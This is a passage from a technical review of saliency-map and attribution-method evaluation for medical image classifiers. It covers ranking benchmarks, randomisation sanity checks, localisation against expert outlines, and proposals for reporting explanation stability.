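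The final "Trust Score" is the average of stability and fidelity. An explanation method that always selected the same few irrelevant features would score close to 1.

The AUC calls for as much caution as the explanations. The test set has 45 records, and a proportional split would put at most one of the three "Acceptable" records in it. The 253 records cover 23 regions over more than a decade, so the same region can appear in both the training and the test data. If a region's malnutrition level rarely changes, a model could get a near-perfect AUC by identifying the region from its soil or population.

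### Is accurate prediction enough?

One response is that the explanations don't matter, because a patient benefits from a correct diagnosis whether or not anyone can explain how the model reached it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers found out how it relieves pain. We can also check a diagnosis against later tests, but we have no correct saliency map to check an explanation against.

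The three studies strengthen this view, perhaps unintentionally, because their measures of explanation quality were often worse guides than accuracy. A hospital that chose an adaptation method by its stability index might have picked T3A, which damaged the predictions most. Better predictions may even bring better maps. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose with accuracy as they trained a network on small images, and suggested that AOPC might be used to judge a network's performance without labels. A simpler explanation is that the output of a poorly trained network may hardly respond to masking, whatever the map highlights.

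Elangovan and Ting reply that this view treats explanations as a debugging aid, when in medicine they are a condition for using a system. They cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, position papers and surveys of clinicians. They argue that if several kinds of evidence lead to equally accurate predictions, developers should choose the network whose explanations are stable, and should test accuracy and stability separately.

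This reply shows that many people want explanations, but not that a stable saliency map gives them what they want. It also doesn't apply to a system that never shows its maps to anyone. A better reason to look beyond accuracy is that a test set can share the flaws of the training data. If a deepfake detector recognises clips by their backgrounds, its AUC will stay high until it is tested on new clips. A faithful map could expose the problem earlier by highlighting the background.

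Accuracy is also hard to measure once a system is in use, because the correct answers may arrive late or never, but comparing maps requires no labels. Bahumanya and colleagues therefore propose logging the stability index during use, so that staff can review the model, recalibrate it or return to the original version if the index falls sharply. In their experiments, such an alarm would have gone off for Tent on EfficientNet-B3, where it isn't clear that the predictions got worse, but not for T3A.

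## Ranking attribution methods instead of models

If one attribution method were clearly the best, ranking reversals between networks would matter much less, because everyone could compare networks with that method. Researchers have built several benchmarks to look for such a method. These benchmarks rank methods mostly by faithfulness, but the rankings also change with the evaluation procedure.

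### Eight methods in 26 test cases

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight attribution methods on ImageNet and on images of food, places and land, the last taken from above. They used six convolutional networks and tested 13 combinations of network and dataset.

They tested each combination in two ways. One test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, as AOPC does. The other removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so accuracy should stay high if the map is faithful. In each of the 26 cases, the area under the accuracy curve determines the methods' ranking.

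Duan and colleagues then compared these orders using Spearman correlation, and counted anything above 0.8 as strong:

| What changes | Pairs of rankings compared | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of removal | 9 | 0 |

With VGG-19, for example, Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but was third-worst on food. However, a correlation of 0.8 is a demanding threshold when ranking eight methods. If one method drops from first to fifth and the other seven keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Most of these rankings could therefore still have a fair amount in common.

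The ranking of methods hardly changed between checkpoints of the same training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on the aerial images, the ranking at epoch 200 differed by a single change from those at epochs 100 and 150, and by slightly more from the one at epoch 50. In the chest X-ray study, the maps themselves changed between checkpoints, but the two findings are compatible because methods can keep their order while all their maps change. The aerial-image checkpoints were probably also more alike than those in the chest X-ray study, which came from before and after Elangovan and Ting unfroze the backbone. The ResNet-18's learning rate shrank along a cosine curve, so if training ended at epoch 200, the rate at epoch 150 was about 15% of its starting value.

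Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, a version of the test that fills the removed pixels with noisy estimates. Its designers wanted the two orders of removal to give consistent rankings. In four cases chosen at random, no two rankings correlated strongly.

### How Meta-Rank combines the rankings

To get one leaderboard from 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues compute a score called Meta-Rank. For every pair of methods, they find the share P of cases in which A beats B and convert it to log-odds. The scores κ should then satisfy

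κ_A − κ_B = log( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose A beats B in 20 of the 26 cases, B beats C in 18, and A beats C in 23. The log-odds are 1.20, 0.81 and 2.04. The first two imply that A should lead C by 2.01, slightly less than the third. The least-squares fit gives scores of 1.08 for A, −0.13 for B and −0.95 for C.

These are the published scores:

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Meta-Rank |
|---|---|---|
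| Input×Gradient | Multiplies the pixel's value by its gradient | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients on the way from a blank image | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | Compares activations with those for a reference image | 1.08 |
| Saliency | Takes the size of the gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | Passes the class score back layer by layer | −0.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Drops negative gradients on the way back | −0.26 |
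| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the previous method's map by Grad-CAM's | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | Passes only positive signals back | −3.97 |

The scores add up to zero, so a positive score means only that a method did better than the average of these eight. Adding another very bad method would raise all the other methods' scores.

The scores also depend on how the program handles one method beating another in all 26 cases. The log-odds are then infinite, so the program has to substitute a finite number, which the paper doesn't give. Deconvolution must have lost all 26 cases to at least one method, because its score is below −2.82, the lowest possible least-squares score without such a result (with natural logarithms). Depending on the substitute, one extra win over Deconvolution could raise a method's score by more than the 0.25 that separates the top two methods.

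Combining the rankings doesn't remove the reversals, either. Ten of the 26 cases use the aerial images, and the top method in the combined ranking may do badly with a different network and different images.

### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces a larger benchmark called LATEC. It tests 17 methods on images, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points in space), with three datasets and three architectures for each data type. It uses 20 metrics, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to changes in the input, and three measure complexity, or how concentrated the map is.

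Klein and colleagues checked whether metrics meant to measure the same quality rank a method similarly. They used Levene's test to compare the spread of the ranks with the spread expected from random ranking. On images, the spread was significantly smaller than random in only 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for robustness. With so few metrics, the test can easily miss moderate agreement, but some disagreements are extreme. LRP Attention, a method for transformers, ranks first out of 17 on three faithfulness metrics and last on another. Its ranks have a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with 4.9 for random ranks.

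Part of the reason is that some metrics resemble some methods. Occlusion, which covers regions of the image, ranks third when the metric also removes regions (the procedure behind AOPC) but 16th when the metric removes single pixels.

Agreement between metrics can be misleading too. The three complexity metrics agreed significantly in every case, but none of them accounts for where the pixels are. They give a few scattered dots a better score than one compact region, and Klein and colleagues doubt that people would find the dots simpler.

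A similar problem affects the robustness ranking, in which Expected Gradients (the GradientSHAP of the FASS study) comes first on images. Three of the six metrics are the closely related measures of relative stability that Agarwal and colleagues proposed. Expected Gradients ranks first on all three, but between sixth and ninth on the other three. If the relative stability measures counted as one metric, it would still lead, with an average rank of 5.75, but Guided Backpropagation would rise from seventh to second, with an average of 6.33.

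Unlike Duan and colleagues, Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carry over from one dataset or architecture to another. Averaging probably explains much of the difference, since LATEC combines the ranks from many metrics, whereas Duan and colleagues compared the results of single tests. Grad-CAM and its relatives were among the exceptions. For faithfulness on images, Grad-CAM++ ranks fourth of 14 methods on the convolutional networks but 11th on the transformer.

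### Natural and medical images

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. They used ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the image half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Each method's overall rank comes from its average over six metrics of faithfulness, localisation and robustness. These are five of the methods:

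| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Vanilla gradients | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Random-direction Integrated Gradients | 11 | 12 | 12 |

(The last two columns end at 12 because each skips two ranks.)

The rankings also changed with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank for ImageNet (2.67) and the worst for CT scans (7.78). Kowsar and colleagues conclude that no method is safe to use everywhere without checking, and recommend different methods for different networks and types of image.

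*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* also argues that training objectives affect the ranking, because different attribution methods rank higher for the transformer and CLIP even though the two models share an architecture. However, the paper's supplement lists patches 16 pixels wide for the transformer and 32 pixels wide for CLIP. A 224 by 224 pixel image is therefore divided into a 14 by 14 grid for the transformer and a 7 by 7 grid for CLIP, so resolution could account for some of the difference in rankings.

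The detailed recommendations warrant caution for other reasons too. Two of the six metrics have identical values in the supplement's ImageNet tables, so one result counts twice. Counting it once moves Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 from second place to a three-way tie for third. The main paper ranks Grad-CAM first in that comparison, but the supplement puts Guided Backpropagation first. On two of the medical datasets, ResNet-50 assigned almost every image to one class, which makes the localisation metrics useless there.

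### Kendall's tau and W

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are by looking at every pair of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for random ones. Eleven methods make 55 pairs. In the overall ranks of Kowsar and colleagues, 35 pairs are in the same order for ResNet-50 and the transformer, 19 are in the opposite order and one is tied, so τ = (35 − 19)/55 = 0.29. It is 0.40 for ResNet-50 and CLIP, and 0.31 for the transformer and CLIP. With 11 methods, τ has to reach about 0.49 to be significant at the 5% level, so no two of these models show clear agreement.

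Kendall's W summarises any number of rankings at once. With m rankings of n methods, let Rᵢ be the sum of method i's ranks and R̄ the average of these sums:

W = 12 · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / ( m² · (n³ − n) )

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and random rankings give 1/m on average. For the three networks, W is 0.63, compared with 0.33 by chance (p ≈ 0.04). But this result depends on including random-direction Integrated Gradients, which Kowsar and colleagues used as a lower bound and which ranked last every time. Without it, W falls to 0.51 and is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.13).

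A low W can be informative. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) tests eight automatic metrics for checking whether a source supports a piece of text. Across four datasets, W was 0.07, well below the 0.25 expected by chance, so the metrics' rankings conflicted more than random ones usually would. Between a dataset of short claims and one of long answers, τ was −0.64, meaning only about five of the 28 pairs of metrics kept their order.

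### Telling a reversal from a near-tie

Tau and W use only the order, so a swap between two methods whose scores differ by 0.001 counts as much as a swap between two whose scores differ by 0.3. To tell these apart, we need the scores and an estimate of how much they vary by chance. If the claim is about an architecture rather than one trained copy, estimating this variation requires training the network several times.

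Suppose we train networks P and Q five times each and score methods A and B on every copy. The table shows A's score minus B's:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.010 to 0.050 |
| Network Q | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.039 to 0.019 |

Method A is clearly better than B on P. B has the better average on Q, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the two methods may be tied there rather than reversed in rank.

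A test for interaction compares A's advantage on the two networks. The difference is 0.03 − (−0.01) = 0.04, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.070, so the choice of network does matter. But an interaction doesn't prove a reversal, because A's advantage could shrink without changing sign. To show a reversal, both intervals in the table would have to exclude zero, one above it and the other below. The same test would work for the X-ray networks, with networks and methods swapped.

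Klein and colleagues looked for ties by testing whether two methods' ranks differ across metrics, but they warn that the test has limited power. It also can't show how retraining would affect the ranks, because they trained each network only once.

### Different methods may answer different questions

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% reported running into conflicting explanations in their daily work. This shows that the problem is familiar, but not how often explanations conflict. Among other solutions, they suggest developing metrics that identify the reliable explanation, but LATEC's results make this harder because the metrics conflict too.

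One response, which Elangovan and Ting largely accept, is that the methods measure different things, so their results should differ. Suppose a model scores an X-ray 1 if it finds a shadow in either lung and 0 otherwise, and an image has a shadow in both. Fading one shadow slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0. Covering one lung doesn't change it either, so occlusion also gives 0. But SHAP splits the score between the lungs, giving each 0.5. All three results are correct, and together they show that a shadow in either lung is enough for a score of 1.

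This works because we know what each of these methods measures, but that is much less clear for LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. It also doesn't cover disagreements caused by random sampling or differences in code.

*EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, averages the rank correlations between methods and interprets a high value as evidence that the conclusions are robust. But Klein and colleagues found that Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT behave very similarly, so agreement among these three adds little evidence of robustness. They are also the top three methods on the Meta-Rank leaderboard.

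*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that their explanations agree. This might make a model simpler and easier to explain, but agreement that a model was trained to produce is not independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat an explanation as a simple function g that approximates the model f around one input. They prove that no single g can be good everywhere if f is too complex for it. The theorem assumes that g belongs to a fixed class of interpretable functions, such as straight lines, and that a valid loss measures the mismatch between f and g. It assumes nothing about the form of the model, its inputs or its outputs.

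Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function in the class can achieve over all inputs. However well g fits f in one neighbourhood of the input, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

For example, let f(x) be the distance of x from zero, for x between −1 and 1, and let the explanations be straight lines. The best line overall is flat at 0.5 and has a largest error of 0.5, so d = 0.5. Around x = 0.5, the line g(x) = x fits perfectly as long as the neighbourhood stays above zero. If the neighbourhood extends to −1, the line has an error of 2 there, because the model outputs 1 and the line predicts −1.

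The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. If some function in the class matches the model exactly, d is 0 and the result is trivial. The proof also builds the second neighbourhood by drawing a line from the input to the point where g fits worst, and that point could be an image that would never occur in practice. So the theorem doesn't predict how often methods will disagree on ordinary X-rays. It doesn't apply directly to Grad-CAM either, because Grad-CAM produces a map from a hidden layer rather than a function that approximates the model's output.

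*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds a more practical condition. It counts an explanation as informative if the user learns more about the model from it than from the prediction alone. Common methods fail this test if we assume little or nothing about the model, but pass it if we can assume that the model is simple or robust. In the example, if we knew that f has no bends near 0.5, we would know how far we can trust the line.

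### Choosing a criterion for faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues proved that the tests of removing and keeping features can conflict. They also give an example in which a third criterion, infidelity, conflicts with both. Infidelity checks whether an explanation predicts how the model's score changes when each feature is removed. The example compares three explanations of a score of 20 from a model with four features.

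| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost when keeping only the top two (lower is better) | Score lost when removing the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first in one comparison. Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such conflicts. People might have rival concepts of faithfulness, they might turn one incomplete concept into different precise claims, or they might measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue for the second. If they are right, neither better measurement nor averaging 20 metrics will resolve the conflicts.

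They use the notice that US lenders must send when refusing credit, which has to state the principal reasons, to show how the intended use can guide the choice of criterion. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo uses a form of SHAP to split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4.

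If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors or improve their chances, this looks like the wrong choice. But ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one changes nothing, so the notice would omit both.

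## Whether a stable map is a correct or useful one

A saliency map can be perfectly stable without depending on the model. A program that always highlighted the middle of the image would have an IoU of 1 after any retraining, fine-tuning or change of architecture, but its maps would contain no information about the networks. Stability is informative only if the map would have changed for a model that worked differently.

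### Replacing the network with a random one

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They compute a map for a trained network, replace the learned weights with random numbers and compute the map again. Random weights contain no learned information, so a map that hardly changes can't show what the trained network has learned. In the main version of the test, they randomise the layers cumulatively, starting nearest the output. This takes 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier.

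When the model's weights were randomized, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

A second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

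The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the likeness with a network that has a single convolutional filter. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby filter outputs are positive. This pattern is the same throughout a plain area, so the gradient is constant there and changes mainly at edges. This happens even with a random filter. Edges often coincide with the object, so someone who already expects the network to have found the object can take such a map as confirmation.

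The result of the test can depend on how similarity is measured. When the top layers were randomized, the Integrated Gradients maps lost their pattern of positive and negative values, and their Spearman correlation with the originals fell to about zero. The maps still looked similar when their absolute values were compared. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image also shapes the map. If five pixels have the values 0, 0, 3, 2 and 0, the map is zero at three of them regardless of the gradients, and two unrelated sets of gradients will highlight the same two pixels. By SSIM, even the Grad-CAM maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

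Arun and colleagues ran the test on chest X-rays with a more definite pass mark. A method passes if the random network's map is less similar to the original than maps of two different X-rays are to each other, on average. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both the collapsed-lung and the pneumonia images, the opposite of the earlier result. XRAI failed on both sets of images.

XRAI's maps were also the most similar when Arun and colleagues compared retrained copies or different architectures. SmoothGrad's maps from retrained copies were the least alike, with SSIM scores less than a third of XRAI's. XRAI would therefore rank first for stability, even though its maps barely depend on what the network has learned. One likely reason is that XRAI divides the image into regions before scoring them, and the region outlines depend only on the image.

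Arun and colleagues count similarity between the maps of retrained copies as a strength, but the glaucoma study *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes Xception, whose maps are relatively similar, as the network least sensitive to changes in the model. Reporting how similar the maps of retrained copies are to each other and to those of a random network would help to settle which reading is right. If the maps of retrained copies have an SSIM of 0.84 with each other and 0.80 with those of a random network, most of the similarity has nothing to do with training.

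Arun and colleagues set a high standard for repeatability using networks trained to locate the abnormality directly. The outputs of two separately trained U-Nets, which outline collapsed lungs, had an SSIM of 0.976. For two RetinaNets, which draw boxes around pneumonia, the SSIM was 0.802, and XRAI was the only saliency method to exceed that. The U-Net score is probably inflated, because the outlines are small and SSIM counts shared empty background as agreement.

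Passing the randomisation test proves little, since a method that produced different random noise for every network would also pass. The test rules out some useless maps but doesn't show that the rest help anyone.

### Can a map warn of a wrong diagnosis?

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested a practical use for saliency maps. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model checked images for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and made 303,768 decisions.

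In the study, a flag is a model's decision that a finding is present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and the hospital, so a reliable warning would have been valuable. Both models' Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test.

The study summarises each map by its enrichment:

E = (share of the map's total score inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

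A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the map's total score, the enrichment is 1.6. Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. Maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Correct flags have more concentrated maps than wrong ones.
3. Adding enrichment to the model's confidence improves the detection of errors at a new hospital.

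The first hypothesis held only for DenseNet-121. Its maps became less concentrated for five of the six findings with enough flags at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi, and did not become more concentrated for any of them. ViT-B/16's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others, so the two models together showed no consistent pattern.

ViT-B/16's overall median enrichment rose from 0.99 at NIH to 1.20 at Stanford, but much of the rise probably comes from the different mix of findings. About a quarter of its NIH flags were for infiltration, a loose term for hazy areas in the lung, and their median enrichment was only 0.58. The Stanford labels don't include infiltration.

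The second hypothesis mostly failed. DenseNet-121's maps were concentrated on the chest for both correct and wrong flags, with medians between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites. ViT-B/16's Grad-CAM maps were nearly uniform, with medians between 0.98 and 1.21.

The next table gives the AUC of each score for ranking correct flags above wrong ones. Confidence is the distance between the model's score and its threshold for raising a flag.

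| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| ViT-B/16, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| ViT-B/16, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

To test the third hypothesis, Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from the model's confidence and the agreement between its predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment. Enrichment changed the AUC by −0.023 to +0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

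The largest loss was for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were associated with correct flags. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so the reversal isn't specific to Grad-CAM. Refitting the detector on Hanoi labels corrected the sign but didn't clearly improve performance.

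A change in the mix of findings and errors alone can cause such a reversal. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.9, maps for fluid always have 1.6, and each hospital has 100 flags of each kind. At the first hospital, 40 of the heart flags and 60 of the fluid flags are correct, so the AUC for enrichment is 0.40. At the second, 60 of the heart flags and 40 of the fluid flags are correct, so the AUC is 0.60. Enrichment can't separate correct flags from wrong ones within either finding at either hospital. The real data look similar. Within individual findings, DenseNet-121's median AUC for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, close to the 0.50 expected by chance.

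The structure of DenseNet-121 also limits how much its maps can reveal about whether a prediction is correct. The network averages its last grid and passes the result to a single linear layer, so the values of the Grad-CAM map, before the final ReLU, add up to the class score minus a constant. The map shows how the evidence is spread over the image but is not an independent check on the score. A confident mistake needs strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct answer.

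Maps were somewhat more useful for findings that the models missed. With a detector refitted on local labels, enrichment raised the AUC by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16 at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. But Chapagai and colleagues think hospitals should use such labels to reset the models' thresholds and confidence scores instead. With the NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 detected under 1% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at Stanford, compared with 42% at NIH, although its AUC for ranking the Stanford cases was still 0.83.

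Enrichment is a coarse measure, because a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as high as one that highlights the diseased area. The study therefore rules out a simple automatic check, but not every use of a map. It didn't test what radiologists would notice if they saw the maps.

### Overlap with what experts mark

Researchers can check a map's location more closely by comparing it with a region that an expert has outlined. The IoU formula is the same, but one mask now comes from the expert, so the score measures localisation instead of stability.

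Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared attribution methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Grad-CAM performed worst relative to the radiologists on small or complex-shaped findings, and it located findings better when the model was more confident. In the new-hospital study, enrichment among flags was almost unrelated to confidence. The two results are compatible because a map can highlight areas inside the chest and still miss the finding.

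Arun and colleagues measured localisation by the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards a map for covering the marked region and little else. They also scored a fixed map, the average of all the experts' regions in the training and validation images:

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Fixed average map | 0.142 | 0.465 |
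| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the fixed map beat seven of the eight attribution methods. It is the same for every patient and every network, so it is perfectly stable. A method can therefore do fairly well on both stability and localisation without using the model. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained for localisation when doctors need to know the location.

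The choice of threshold affects these scores too. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to recognise drowning in CT scans taken after death. Four radiological technologists outlined the relevant signs in the lungs and airways. These are the median IoUs with their outlines:

| Network | AUC | IoU, original map | IoU, Otsu's method |
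|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

AlexNet ranked first by IoU with the original maps, but VGG16 ranked first when Otsu's method kept only the strongest areas. With the original maps, the IoU ranking was the reverse of the AUC ranking, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the better classifiers may have overfitted the small dataset. However, the typical Inception-ResNet-V2 map covered the whole outlined region and was about seven times as large as that region, so its low IoU may reflect a diffuse map more than irrelevant evidence. AlexNet's median IoU also varied from 0.42 to 0.52 across the four annotators.

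Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger networks produce better maps. They used 11 models, five attribution methods and three datasets, and trained each model with three seeds. One of their two measures is relevance rank accuracy (RRA), the share of the map's top K pixels that lie inside the expert's region, where K is the number of pixels in that region. The top K pixels and the region have the same area, so for a single image IoU = RRA/(2 − RRA), and an RRA of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 1/3. A random map's expected RRA is the share of the image that the region covers.

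| Dataset | AUC | RRA | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.195 to 0.377 | 0.181 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.293 to 0.458 | 0.297 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.77 to 0.87 | 0.009 to 0.033 | 0.014 |

Cedro and Chlebus compared models of different sizes within the same family in 90 cases. The differences were significant in 42, and the largest model came first in 11 of these. Each family has two to four sizes, so if size made no difference, the largest would be expected to come first in about 14 of the 42. The results therefore give no sign that larger models have better maps, but they don't show that smaller ones do either.

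The collapsed-lung scores are close to chance, although most of the models classified the images fairly well. Resolution is part of the problem for Grad-CAM, because the average marked region has 709 pixels and a single cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels of the image. But Integrated Gradients, which scores individual pixels, did little better. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may rely on something outside the marked regions.

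### Missing the lesion and describing the model

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest. Suppose a model has learned to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. A map that highlights the tube would have an IoU of 0 with the expert's region, yet it would describe the model correctly. Overlap with the region and faithfulness to the model can come apart in two ways:

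| Model relies on | Map highlights | Overlap with expert's region | Faithful to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Collapse | High | Yes |
| Collapse | Tube | Low | No |
| Tube | Tube | Low | Yes |
| Tube | Collapse | High | No |

The last case is the most dangerous because the map reassures doctors about a model that will miss untreated patients. A stability score can't distinguish between the four cases, since any of them could recur in every retrained copy of the model. In the authenticity study, the network with the most stable Grad-CAM maps had apparently learned to assess little more than image quality.

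Researchers can edit the image to find out what the model relies on. If removing the tube changes the prediction and removing the visible signs of collapse doesn't, the model relies on the tube. AOPC uses the same principle, but it masks the regions the map ranks highest instead of testing a specific explanation.

A model may be using good evidence even if its saliency map overlaps little with the regions experts marked. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that these regions may leave out some of the cues that matter for a diagnosis. For example, an enlarged heart can support a diagnosis of fluid in the lungs, though it lies outside the area where the fluid appears.

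A map that changes can also be accurate. Suppose developers discover that the model relies on the tube and retrain it on X-rays taken before treatment. If the model now relies on the collapse, an accurate map should move there. The IoU between the old and new maps might be 0, while the overlap with the expert's region rises from 0 to 0.6. A map that stayed on the tube would be perfectly stable but wrong about the new model.

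## Proposals for reporting and regulating explanation stability

Elangovan and Ting end their paper with four proposals:

1. Papers that evaluate the stability, faithfulness or trustworthiness of explanations should use at least two attribution methods with different mathematical foundations.
2. Manufacturers should name the attribution method when they ask regulators to clear a medical device, and validate the device again if they change the method.
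3. Developers and hospitals choosing between equally accurate networks should prefer the one whose stability depends least on the method.
4. Benchmarks should penalise models that score well under one method and badly under another.

### Two methods in every paper

Under the rule for papers, reviewers at conferences and journals would ask whether the researchers had tried several kinds of attribution method and, if not, whether they had limited their claims to the methods they used. This would make selective reporting harder. At present, a researcher could publish InceptionV3's LayerCAM score of 0.777 and leave out its Grad-CAM++ score of 0.643.

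The rule's weakness is that two related methods may agree for shared reasons. Suppose each method makes an unstable network look stable 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. But if the second method reproduces the first one's result in three cases out of four, both are wrong 16% of the time, so the second test adds little.

Elangovan and Ting give pixel-wise and globally pooled gradients as their example of two different foundations. These are their descriptions of LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which are closely related methods. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also reports high correlations among gradient-based methods other than the plain gradient, so a paper could satisfy the rule requiring different foundations without providing a very independent test.

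Very different methods create the opposite problem, since they may disagree only because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, suggest these checks before anyone reports a disagreement:

- Do both methods explain the same output, in the same units (pixels or patches, for example)?
- Do they treat a missing feature in the same way, and compare the image with the same baseline?
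- How much of the difference disappears when each method gets more samples or steps?

Agreement between closely related methods therefore proves little, as does disagreement between very different ones. A better rule might require comparison with one method of each kind. For LayerCAM, these could be Grad-CAM++ and occlusion.

### When one method is enough

Elangovan and Ting argue that stability under one saliency method doesn't imply stability under another. Some researchers would say that a single method is enough if they choose it well for the network and the task, but Elangovan and Ting reply that the field has no agreed way to choose one and that Grad-CAM dominates medical imaging by convention.

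The first part of this reply is too strong, because HiResCAM gives exact contributions for networks with a single linear layer after the last convolutional layer, and that is a principled reason to choose it for those networks. But the contributions are exact only for the last step of the calculation, because each location on the grid already combines information from a large part of the image.

The second part matters only for general claims. If a product shows radiologists only LayerCAM maps, they don't need to worry about a low score under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting accept claims limited in this way.

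### Naming the method in regulatory filings

Elangovan and Ting worry that a regulator could clear a device with one kind of saliency map and a hospital could then use another. They cite a review of 140 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearances, covering 104 AI products, in which only 37% provided explanations and the filings did not consistently name the method.

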